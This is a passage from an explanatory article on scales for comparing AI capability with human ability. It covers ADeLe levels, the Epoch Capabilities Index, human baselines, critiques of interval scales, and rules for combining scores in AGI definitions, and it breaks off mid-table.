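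The base changes the meaning of a level considerably. Solving the formula for p gives p = B^(−L), so at level 4, one person in 10,000 would succeed with base 10 and about one in 680 with base 5.1. In a world of eight billion people, that is 800,000 people with base 10 and about 12 million with base 5.1. For knowledge, the larger number is easier to believe, because level 4 is undergraduate material and universities have surely taught natural science to more than 800,000 people now alive.

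Neither figure should be taken literally, though, because the formula uses only the slope of the fitted line and ignores its starting height, or intercept. For knowledge the intercept is 0.80, so the line puts level 4 at 0.71 × 4 + 0.80 = 3.64. The researchers had added 0.5 to every estimated difficulty to place it in the middle of its band. Subtracting that leaves 3.14, and 10^3.14 is about 1,400. The whole line therefore implies that one person in 1,400 succeeds, half as many as the base alone implies. The same calculation for other dimensions gives these results:

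| Dimension | Fitted base | Level 4 from the base alone | Level 4 from the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 89,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 41,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 680 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 27 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 21 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 71 |

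On either calculation, millions of ordinary people reach level 4 in comprehension but very few reach level 4 in attention, so averaging a system's levels in the two would make no sense. The exact figures are much less certain. Easy questions far outnumber hard ones in the data, and one of the tests gives people two minutes for 13 questions, so it can't measure how well they do tasks that take hours. For social understanding, the fitted line slopes downwards, which would mean that higher-rated questions are easier. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions at levels 3 and 4.

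### Extrapolating to eight billion people

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on these questions. Romero and colleagues instead asked language models to estimate how such a sample would perform. In one prompt, they described a PISA problem about walking speed that 19% of the tested 15-year-olds had solved. They then asked for the probability that a person chosen at random from the world's population in 2025 would answer correctly, taking into account factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. They put such questions to five models in 27 wordings.

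To check the method, the researchers gave the models problems with known answers. They told the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the models' adjustments helped. Their average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for reusing the subgroup's rate. On TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science in dozens of countries, the models' errors were 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for reusing the subgroup's rate. The unadjusted rates ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately than the models' estimates did. Their correlation with the true rates was 0.83, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the models, where 1 would be a perfect match.

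Both checks were easier than the real problem, because each subgroup was part of the group whose results the model had to estimate. Success on TIMSS also varied by country, with a correlation of about 0.59 for a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 for one that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. The researchers interpret this pattern as a useful measure of cultural distance and as evidence that the method doesn't fail at random. Even if they are right, an estimate for humanity has to work outside the English-speaking world, where most people live.

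Estimates for the world population also varied between models. On the ICAR questions, DeepSeek v3.1's worldwide estimates differed from the test-takers' results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34, so the two models' estimates were at least 17 points apart on average. Without measuring how the world population performs on these questions, there is no way to tell which model's estimates were more accurate.

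Another problem is that the checks measured errors in percentage points, while the scale is logarithmic. A three-point error hardly matters for a question that half of humanity can answer, but for a question that one person in 10,000 can answer, it would turn 0.01% into 3% and move the level from 4 to 1.5. The ICAR results can't show whether the models make such errors, because the questions are multiple choice. Random guessing among four options already corresponds to level 0.6, so a question could be much above that level only if it misled people into choosing wrong answers.

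Romero and colleagues argue that the choice of reference matters less than applying it consistently. The metre, for example, was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the pole to the equator, and it remained a good unit even though the original survey was slightly off. This argument works if the error is the same for every dimension. If language models overestimate how many people can reason spatially and underestimate how many can concentrate, the unit changes from one dimension to the next, which undermines the comparisons the scale is meant to allow.

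A survey of several thousand randomly chosen people across a dozen countries would be enough to check the estimates at levels 0 to 2, but not at level 4. If one person in 10,000 can do a task, a sample of 5,000 people would more likely than not include no one who can. For rare skills, researchers would have to find people who have them and estimate how many others do, which brings back the problems of recruiting experts.

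The choice of population also poses a problem. "The whole world" includes babies and people with dementia, as the researchers point out, so an AI can exceed the average of humanity more easily than the average of healthy, educated adults. Morris and colleagues' ladder sets a higher bar because it uses skilled adults. Converting between the two scales requires knowing how common a skill is. If one person in 100 has a skill, the top 1% of them are one in 10,000 worldwide, so a virtuoso would be at level 4 on a base-10 scale.

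### Progress on the ADeLe scales since 2023

The ADeLe ratings are useful even without an estimate for humanity. A model that scores 4 on a dimension should succeed about half the time on questions rated 4 on that dimension and no higher than 4 on any other. The scores of 21 language models, plotted by release date, show steady gains in every group of dimensions. The best scores have risen almost linearly, except possibly in attention, and had passed level 5 in every group by 2025.

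One human reference point is an imaginary pupil who takes 183 TIMSS questions for 13- and 14-year-olds, correctly answers every question that at least 20% of real pupils got right, and gets the rest wrong. This pupil represents roughly the top fifth of the age group. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, language models overtook the imaginary pupil in every group of dimensions where the data allowed a comparison. In 2024 and 2025, they reached the level of most questions requiring graduate-level knowledge.

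The imaginary pupil is more consistent than any real one, since good pupils miss some easy questions and solve some hard ones. But the comparison is more reliable than the one-in-680 figure because it uses measured success rates from many countries and doesn't require a guess about the rest of humanity. Results above level 5 are less reliable because ADeLe's first version has no questions rated above 5, so a score of 6 is extrapolated from how reliably a model answers questions that are too easy for it. The tests were also limited to text, allowed no tools and didn't include Anthropic's Claude models, so the best scores are probably too low.

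### Whether equal steps are equal progress

On all these scales, even if AI has climbed one tier a year, it may not climb the next one within a year. AI Impacts, a research project that gathers historical evidence for AI forecasting, has studied how long machines took to cross the range of human skill. Chess programs took about 50 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, and Go programs took over 30. In image classification, which means sorting photographs into categories, AI took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

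The chess figure covers progress from beginner level to beyond the world champion, while the image figure covers only the benefit of training, which is modest for sorting photographs. These times still count against the idea that the whole human range is so narrow that AI will always cross it in a few years. A forecaster in 1980 who had seen chess programs overtake beginners and expected them to beat the world champion soon afterwards would have been wrong by well over a decade.

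Calendar time is an uneven measure of progress because the resources going into AI have changed. Chess programs spent much of their 50 years on computers far less powerful than today's, and far more money and computing power went into the language models that moved up AISI's tiers. AI could now cross the same range of human ability in much less time than the decades it once took.

Whether two steps are equal depends on the unit. On Romero and colleagues' scale, each step multiplies rarity by the same factor, but only if one base fits the whole dimension. For comprehension, the straight line accounts for only 43% of the variation in average difficulty between levels, so some steps are probably much larger than others. The ADeLe knowledge levels follow stages of schooling, which differ in length, and far fewer people complete the higher stages. The straight line for volume is easier to interpret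 because, above the lowest levels, each step is a tenfold increase in the time a person would need. A steady rise on that scale means that the length of tasks AI can handle has grown exponentially.

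## Combining many tests into one capability score

The OECD's levels and AISI's cybersecurity tiers depend on experts' judgement of how hard a task is. Researchers can instead infer difficulty from test results. A test is hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model is capable if it does well on hard tests. These definitions depend on each other, but with enough results a computer can estimate difficulty and capability together. This gives each model a capability score, a single number for its general ability based on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out a simple way to calculate one.

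Ho and colleagues had to combine benchmarks because no single one can distinguish between models across the whole range of ability. GPT-2 was much better than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. No one has run every model on every benchmark, either. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for their 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or 19%. Epoch AI had run some of these tests with a consistent set-up. The other scores came from outside sources, whose prompts and tools varied.

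### How overlapping tests make one scale

The method predicts each score from three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which has an S-shaped graph. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The slope α reflects how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and scores rise quickly once models reach that level. If they range from easy to very hard, α is small and scores rise slowly. With a slope of 1, a model needs to gain 4.4 units of capability to raise its score from 10% to 90%, compared with 1.5 units with a slope of 3.

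When a model takes two tests, its scores show how their difficulties compare, which makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. An old model takes only the first test and scores 27%. A newer model takes both, scoring 73% on the first and 27% on the second. The newest model takes only the second and scores 73%. On the logistic curve, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the test's difficulty, and 73% puts it one unit above. The newer model is therefore one unit above the first test and one unit below the second, so the second test is two units harder. The old model is one unit below the first test and the newest model is one unit above the second, so the newest model is four units more capable than the old one.

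Without the model that took both tests, the second test and the newest model could slide up or down the scale together without changing any prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with three or fewer benchmark scores. From the remaining data they estimated 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, 255 numbers in all. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. This takes seconds.

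The formula comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together, on one scale. Item response theory is usually applied to individual questions, but many benchmarks publish only an average, so Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as a single item. For example, the roughly 16,000 questions in MMLU count as one score. One drawback is that the result depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

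### The zero and the unit

Test scores alone cannot determine the zero or the unit of the scale. The zero is arbitrary because predictions depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, C − D. The unit is arbitrary because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves every prediction the same. For example, 1.5 × (2.54 − 2.0) and 0.75 × (5.08 − 4.0) both equal 0.81.

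Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point and unit by convention, giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Since these numbers mean little on their own, the researchers suggest comparing other gaps with the gap between two well-known models. For example, o1-mini has a capability of 2.16, so its lead over GPT-4 is about half of GPT-5's.

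The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale set the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. The two models were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one of those units equals about 24 index points. The original estimates for o3 and Claude 3 Opus convert to 147 and 127. These match their current index values to the nearest point, so a year of new models and benchmarks has hardly changed the scores of these older models.

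Epoch AI gave these values, with 90% confidence intervals, on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
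| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |

The top four are within 1.5 points of one another, and the interval of each contains the estimates of the other three, so their order is uncertain. Newer models have since overtaken them. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November, their successors GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had the two highest scores. Lee's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 162, slightly higher than in September. Such shifts are normal because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so a new result for one model can change the others.

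### How well one number predicts the scores

A single capability score is useful only if it predicts how models do on particular tests. Ho and colleagues measured this with R², the share of variation in scores that the predictions explain. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Epoch AI uses the same curves in reverse to plot how it expects a model with a given index value to score on each benchmark.

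The remaining errors tend to differ by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a geography test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to the general capability score. Burnham calls the second "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

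Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a test that is slightly too hard looks much the same as one that is far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### Groups of people on the same scale

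The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the method to compare AI with people. It added human baselines to the data, treating each group of people as another model, and estimated each group's capability from its scores. The Lab's main analysis used 30 of the 38 benchmarks, most of them technical or scientific.

| Group | Capability | Human scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, TriviaQA 79.7%, ScienceQA 88.4% |
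| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH 40%, OSWorld (computer use) 72.4%, GSM8K (school mathematics) 96.8% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

These capabilities can predict how the groups would score on tests they have never taken. For an average human taking a test with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 1.5, α(C − D) is 1.5 × (0.55 − 2.0) = −2.175, so the predicted score is σ(−2.175), or about 10%. The same calculation predicts 33% for the skilled generalist, whose α(C − D) is 1.5 × (1.54 − 2.0) = −0.69, and 69% for the domain expert, whose α(C − D) is 1.5 × (2.54 − 2.0) = 0.81. The committee should score 81% and the top performer 98%.

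On the Lab's scale, the skilled generalist is just below Claude 3 Opus and the domain expert is level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5, at 2.81, is between the domain expert and the committee. A rough conversion to Epoch AI's index, based on models that appear on both scales, puts domain experts at about 145, the committee at about 153 and the top performer between 175 and 190. GPT-6 Astra, at 166, would have passed the committee but not the top performer.

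All of this depends on two to four scores per group, and some of those are weak. The benchmark's creators guessed the MMLU score for experts rather than measuring it. The committee's 79.6% on PRBench Finance, a test of professional finance questions, is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not how well they would answer the questions. The MATH scores come from one student and one Olympiad medallist who answered problems of all levels, but the Lab entered them as scores on level 5, the hardest. Both people would presumably have done worse on level 5 alone, so this error makes their groups look more capable.

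With so few scores, an error in one can shift the estimate for a whole tier. On a test with a slope of 1.5, and ignoring guessing, the two expert scores on GPQA Diamond correspond to capabilities 0.42 units apart, which is almost the whole gap between the domain expert and the committee. The top performer's estimate is even more sensitive because the curve flattens near 100%. If the medallist had scored 95% instead of 90% on such a test, the implied capability would have been half a unit higher. The top performer's estimate of 4.53 is therefore a poor guide to how far AI is from the best people, and the Lab's projection that models will reach it in late 2027 is equally unreliable.

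### When average people ranked above experts

The Lab also ran the analysis with all 38 benchmarks, and this time the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

This happens because the method infers difficulty mostly from AI models' scores. Some tests of common sense are easy for people but were hard for the models in the data, so the method rates them as very difficult. Three volunteers scored 100% on VPCT, a test of intuition about physical objects in pictures, and nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning puzzles. If such a test had an estimated difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1.5, a group that scored 84% on it would have a capability of 4.1, far above the domain expert's 2.54. A perfect score raises the estimate even more, because no finite capability predicts exactly 100%, so a higher estimate always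 fits better.

Chemists would presumably do just as well on puzzles about everyday objects, but nobody had recorded their scores. The experts in the data had taken only difficult academic tests, on which they lost marks, and the average people had hardly taken those tests. For a group of people, the method cannot account for the fact that someone who can answer graduate-level chemistry questions can also say which way a ball will roll.

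To see how much the missing scores mattered, the Lab filled some of the gaps with its own estimates. Most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, but the average human's estimated capability was still too high. The Lab thinks the remaining problem is the lack of scores for average people on hard benchmarks. Researchers could collect those scores fairly cheaply by giving the same broad set of tests to people at every level of expertise.

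The Lab's main analysis avoids the problem by removing eight benchmarks and keeping those on which people and AI find roughly the same things difficult. With tests chosen that way, the Lab could expect the average human to score below the generalist and the generalist below the expert, so that order is weak evidence that the scale works. The claim that AI has passed domain experts also becomes narrower, because it applies to technical and scientific questions and leaves out most of the tasks on which ordinary people had clearly outperformed AI. The Lab states this restriction and is working on a version with several axes.

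More data would not remove the underlying difficulty. Gregory Lewis, a researcher who wrote a long critique of AI capability scales, points out that a common axis works for comparing people because human brains are broadly alike, and for comparing language models because they also resemble one another. The two axes are only loosely related. Ranking tasks by difficulty for people would give quite a different order from ranking them by difficulty for AI, and a group of people can have only one position on a scale built from the AI ranking.

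When a reader objected that average people and experts are still employable, the Lab replied that its tiers refer only to accuracy on closed-ended tests. Workplace results support that caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

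### The case against the vertical axis

Plotted over time, the index forms a fairly straight line that has been steeper since 2024. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Lewis argues that the shape of such a line means very little.

Judging whether progress is speeding up, or whether one release was a bigger leap than another, requires comparing the sizes of gaps between scores. That comparison needs an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal differences in capability. Epoch AI treats its index as an interval scale, writing that a 10-point jump should in theory be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150.

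According to Lewis, those equal steps come from the logistic curve, not the data. On that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a test with a slope of 1 takes one unit of capability, and going from 73% to 88% takes another. If the curve were a straight line between 0% and 100%, the second step would be about two-thirds as large as the first. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, which fitted the benchmark data almost equally well (R² values of 0.864 and 0.868), so benchmark scores give no reason to prefer one set of intervals to the other.

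The method also assumes that the benchmarks' curves all have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. Without this assumption, there would be no way to separate a change in the models from a change in the tests. Statistical methods that don't need it, such as Mokken scaling, recover only the order of the test-takers.

Such changes in the tests are likely, because researchers design new benchmarks to tell current models apart. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Many of the new ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the reasoning models of the same period are especially good at. The index could therefore be rising faster partly because what it measures has changed. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the slopes would look the same if the tests had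 only become more discriminating and the method had corrected for it. Schools have a similar problem when they link tests for different ages, because the gaps between pupils seem to widen or narrow as they grow up depending on the statistical method.

The last step in Lewis's argument would apply even to a perfect scale of test performance. In chess, being good and winning games are nearly the same thing, so a rating based on wins measures what people care about, but being good at software engineering is not the same as solving benchmark problems. Lewis compares relying on benchmarks to judging footballers by their sprint speed. Faster players are better, other things being equal, but a tenth of a second doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of footballing ability.

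People's impressions of past models give some support to this view. Ho and colleagues estimate that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was perhaps twice that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found it less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change seem gradual, or that sparse data make their estimates for early models unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the size of a gap on this scale doesn't measure impressiveness. All three explanations are plausible, and nobody has an independent measure of impressiveness to decide between them.

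### Order and prediction without equal steps

The best reply to Lewis is that an index can be useful without equal intervals. Only the order matters when we say that one model is more capable than another, or that a model has passed a group of experts. Lewis accepts that benchmark scores can roughly order models, and also finds that the index values correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks, so replacing them with ranks changes little.

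Predicting scores does not require equal intervals either. Suppose that someone replaces every capability C with u = e^C and every difficulty D with v = e^D. The formula becomes

score = u^α / (u^α + v^α)

and every predicted score stays exactly the same. The distances do not. On the Lab's scale, the steps from average human to skilled generalist, domain expert and top performer are 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0 units. On the new scale they are about 3, 8 and 80. The first version suggests that each tier is a similar climb, and the second that nearly all of the climb is at the end. Since both make the same predictions, no benchmark result could show which is right.

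Capability scores can also predict results outside the benchmarks in the index. Ho and colleagues compared the scores with estimates of the longest software tasks, measured in human working time, that each model can complete with a 50% success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where capability predicted the logarithm of task length with an R² of 0.85. The R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. On the fitted line, one unit of capability corresponds to a fortyfold increase in task length. Linear growth in capability scores therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length, and the high correlation does not show that either scale measures the true pace of progress.

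This defence works best for models that are far apart. GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on any reasonable mix of tests, but the order near the top depends on the mix. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for some fields. A mathematics index of 170 means a model does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 170. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra has 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Astra's two-point lead in the general index could disappear if Epoch AI added enough difficult coding benchmarks.

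## Broad knowledge against specialist depth

People and AI are hard to rank against each other because their knowledge is spread differently. A specialist knows one field thoroughly and most others slightly, while a language model knows a good deal about nearly all of them. Breadth is the number of fields in which a person or model reaches a given level, and depth is the level they reach in a single field. Whether a broad AI ranks above a deep specialist depends on the aggregation rule, the method of combining several scores into one.

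Suppose an AI scores 75 in each of ten fields, and each of ten specialists scores 90 in a different field and 20 in the other nine. A specialist's average is (90 + 9 × 20) / 10 = 27, so the AI beats every specialist by 48 points on average. In each field, though, the specialist in that field beats the AI by 15 points. A team of all ten, with each specialist answering the questions in their own field, scores 90 in every field.

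| Comparison | AI | One specialist | Team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten fields | 75 | 27 | 90 |
| The specialist's own field | 75 | 90 | 90 |
| Weakest field | 75 | 20 | 90 |

A company could truthfully advertise this AI as better overall than any of the ten specialists, even though in each field one of them beats it. Altman's phrase, a PhD-level expert in any topic, is a stronger claim because it requires the AI to match each specialist in their own field.

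An employer would weight the fields by how often they come up. If a share w of the work is in the specialist's own field, the specialist's score is 90w + 20(1 − w), which exceeds the AI's 75 when w is above about 79%. A chemist is therefore a better choice than the AI for a job that is almost entirely chemistry, but the AI is a better choice for a help desk that gets questions about everything.

Some questions also need two fields at once, such as chemistry and law. If the scores are treated as chances of success, the AI solves such a problem 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time, and the chemist alone 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. A chemist and a lawyer together solve it 81% of the time, provided someone knows whom to ask and the two lose nothing in explaining their fields to each other.

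### Averages and weakest links

The choice of rule matters even more when one score is very low. A system with nine scores of 90 and one of 0 has an arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of 81. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, is 0, and so is its minimum.

The arithmetic mean suits tasks that each need only one ability and need each ability equally often. On a random mix of such tasks, this system would average 81. The geometric mean suits tasks that need every ability in turn, because the chances of success then multiply and a single zero makes the whole task impossible. The minimum shows whether any ability falls below an acceptable level. An airline would use it to assess pilots, because flying perfectly doesn't make up for being unable to land.

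If the 0 rises to 1, perhaps through one lucky answer, the arithmetic mean goes from 81 to 81.1 and the minimum from 0 to 1, but the geometric mean jumps from 0 to 57. A test's zero point is also arbitrary. The geometric mean is therefore an unreliable way to combine test scores, although it is often right to count a total failure as more than a tenth of the result.

### Ten abilities and one AGI score

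*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of data on which test scores rise and fall together. The test scores ten broad abilities from the theory and combines them using an arithmetic mean. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so 100 points, or 100%, means AGI.

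| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zero for memory storage is the most striking entry. The tasks are ordinary, such as recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day or summarising the ending of a story the user showed the system the day before. Neither model could do them to any appreciable degree. Retrieval is a separate ability that covers knowledge from training, and both models earned points there for producing ideas quickly but none for avoiding invented facts.

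This pattern is an example of jaggedness, the unevenness of an AI's abilities relative to people's. Human abilities tend to rise together, so a person with full marks in mathematics can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation, but an AI's full marks are little evidence that it can do the same. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives another example from before the mathematical results of autumn 2026: frontier models could not finish a children's Pokémon game.

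In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' project still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% figure therefore describes a model from 2025 and doesn't show how much of the gap later models have closed.

Equal weights are the easiest part of the score to criticise. GPT-5 averages 97% on the three abilities closest to school subjects (knowledge, literacy and mathematics) and 40% on the other seven. With equal weights, the three count for 30% of the total. If they counted for half, GPT-5 would score 68%, and if they counted for a tenth, 46%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. They write that an AI with a score of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the skill profile (the separate scores) along with the total.

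The AGI score is also capped, so it measures breadth up to a fixed level and ignores any depth beyond it. Full marks in mathematics represent the ability of a highly proficient, well-educated person. GPT-5 already had all 10 points in 2025, and a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10. The cap is deliberate, because the definition concerns a well-educated adult and not the combined knowledge of all such adults, but it makes the score useless for comparing AI with specialists.

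### Alternatives to the simple average

An arithmetic mean treats a strength in one ability as compensation for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for general intelligence, because a system with no memory cannot make up for it with excellent mathematics. Fourati uses a formula that covers all the usual means:

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

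Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. If p is 1, M is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean. If p is −1, M is the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce more. As p falls further, M approaches the minimum score. Fourati's measure is the average of M over all values of p from −1 to 1.

The table below applies these rules to an earlier version of the same scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58. The last column applies them to Fourati's hypothetical successor, which scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5.

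| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 | 61 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 | 55 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7 | 24 | 55 |

A modest improvement in memory adds three points to the arithmetic mean but more than doubles the combined measure, covering about two-fifths of that measure's remaining distance to AGI. A forecaster who tracked the combined measure would therefore see much more progress than one who tracked the mean.

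GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 is partly an artefact of how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5 scored zero on memory, which would make its geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaced each zero with one millionth of the full score. A floor of 1% would have given 39, 23 points higher, though nobody can measure the difference between a memory score of 0.0001% and one of 1%.

Fourati defends the combined measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model got about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because the match depends on how hard the benchmark's designers made the puzzles. Fourati's better evidence is that the problem recurs inside each ability. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is itself an average of good results in deduction and planning and a zero for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated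 rule from feedback. A weighted geometric mean lowers the 70% to 19%.

How far a model's strengths can offset its weaknesses is partly a question of fact. Developers already work around the lack of long-term memory by putting an entire codebase into a model's working memory, and reduce invented facts by connecting the model to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long working memory takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs that require days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, the arithmetic mean overstates a model's ability on long jobs, though it is a fair guide to short ones.

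### A profile in place of a total

Burnell and colleagues keep the scores separate, so they do not need to choose how to average them. Their list for Google DeepMind has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. An AI's profile shows its percentile on each faculty relative to their sample of educated adults.

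The two lists of ten divide the mind differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give general knowledge and mathematics a tenth of the total each. Burnell and colleagues put factual knowledge of every subject, from law to medicine, under memory, and make attention and metacognition separate faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues also give speed a tenth of the AGI score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on hardware. Averaging each list would therefore give the same AI two different totals, and broad knowledge would count for much less in the Burnell list.

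The profile is interpreted roughly by its lowest score. A system below the median adult in even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

Few people would meet this standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in 11. An AI that meets the standard is therefore more evenly capable than most of the people it is compared with, though an AI could fail it and still be as well-rounded as a typical adult.

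The framework is still a plan, and the three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published describe hypothetical systems, because good tests do not yet exist for much of the list. When Google DeepMind announced the framework in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing, and the company offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of them. Those tests will also need to account for the tools an AI can use. If an AI can search the web during a history quiz, its score measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

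### Four skills estimated from existing benchmarks

While those tests are being built, researchers can look for separate skills in existing benchmark results. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this in August 2026, after its single scale ranked average people above experts. Most people do far better than many models on simple visual puzzles and far worse on GPQA, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both.

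The Lab's new model gives each test-taker four abilities, A₁ to A₄, and each benchmark four weights, w₁ to w₄, for how much each ability counts on it. The predicted score is

g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − D)

As before, D is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the logistic curve, while g is the score from blind guessing. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong one can make up for a weak one, just as in an arithmetic mean. On a benchmark that weights two abilities equally, a test-taker with 3 and −1 gets the same score as one with 1 and 1. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation never converged. This failure may be due to thin data, and it does not show that skills offset one another.

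Nobody told the model what the four abilities were. The Lab named each one after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
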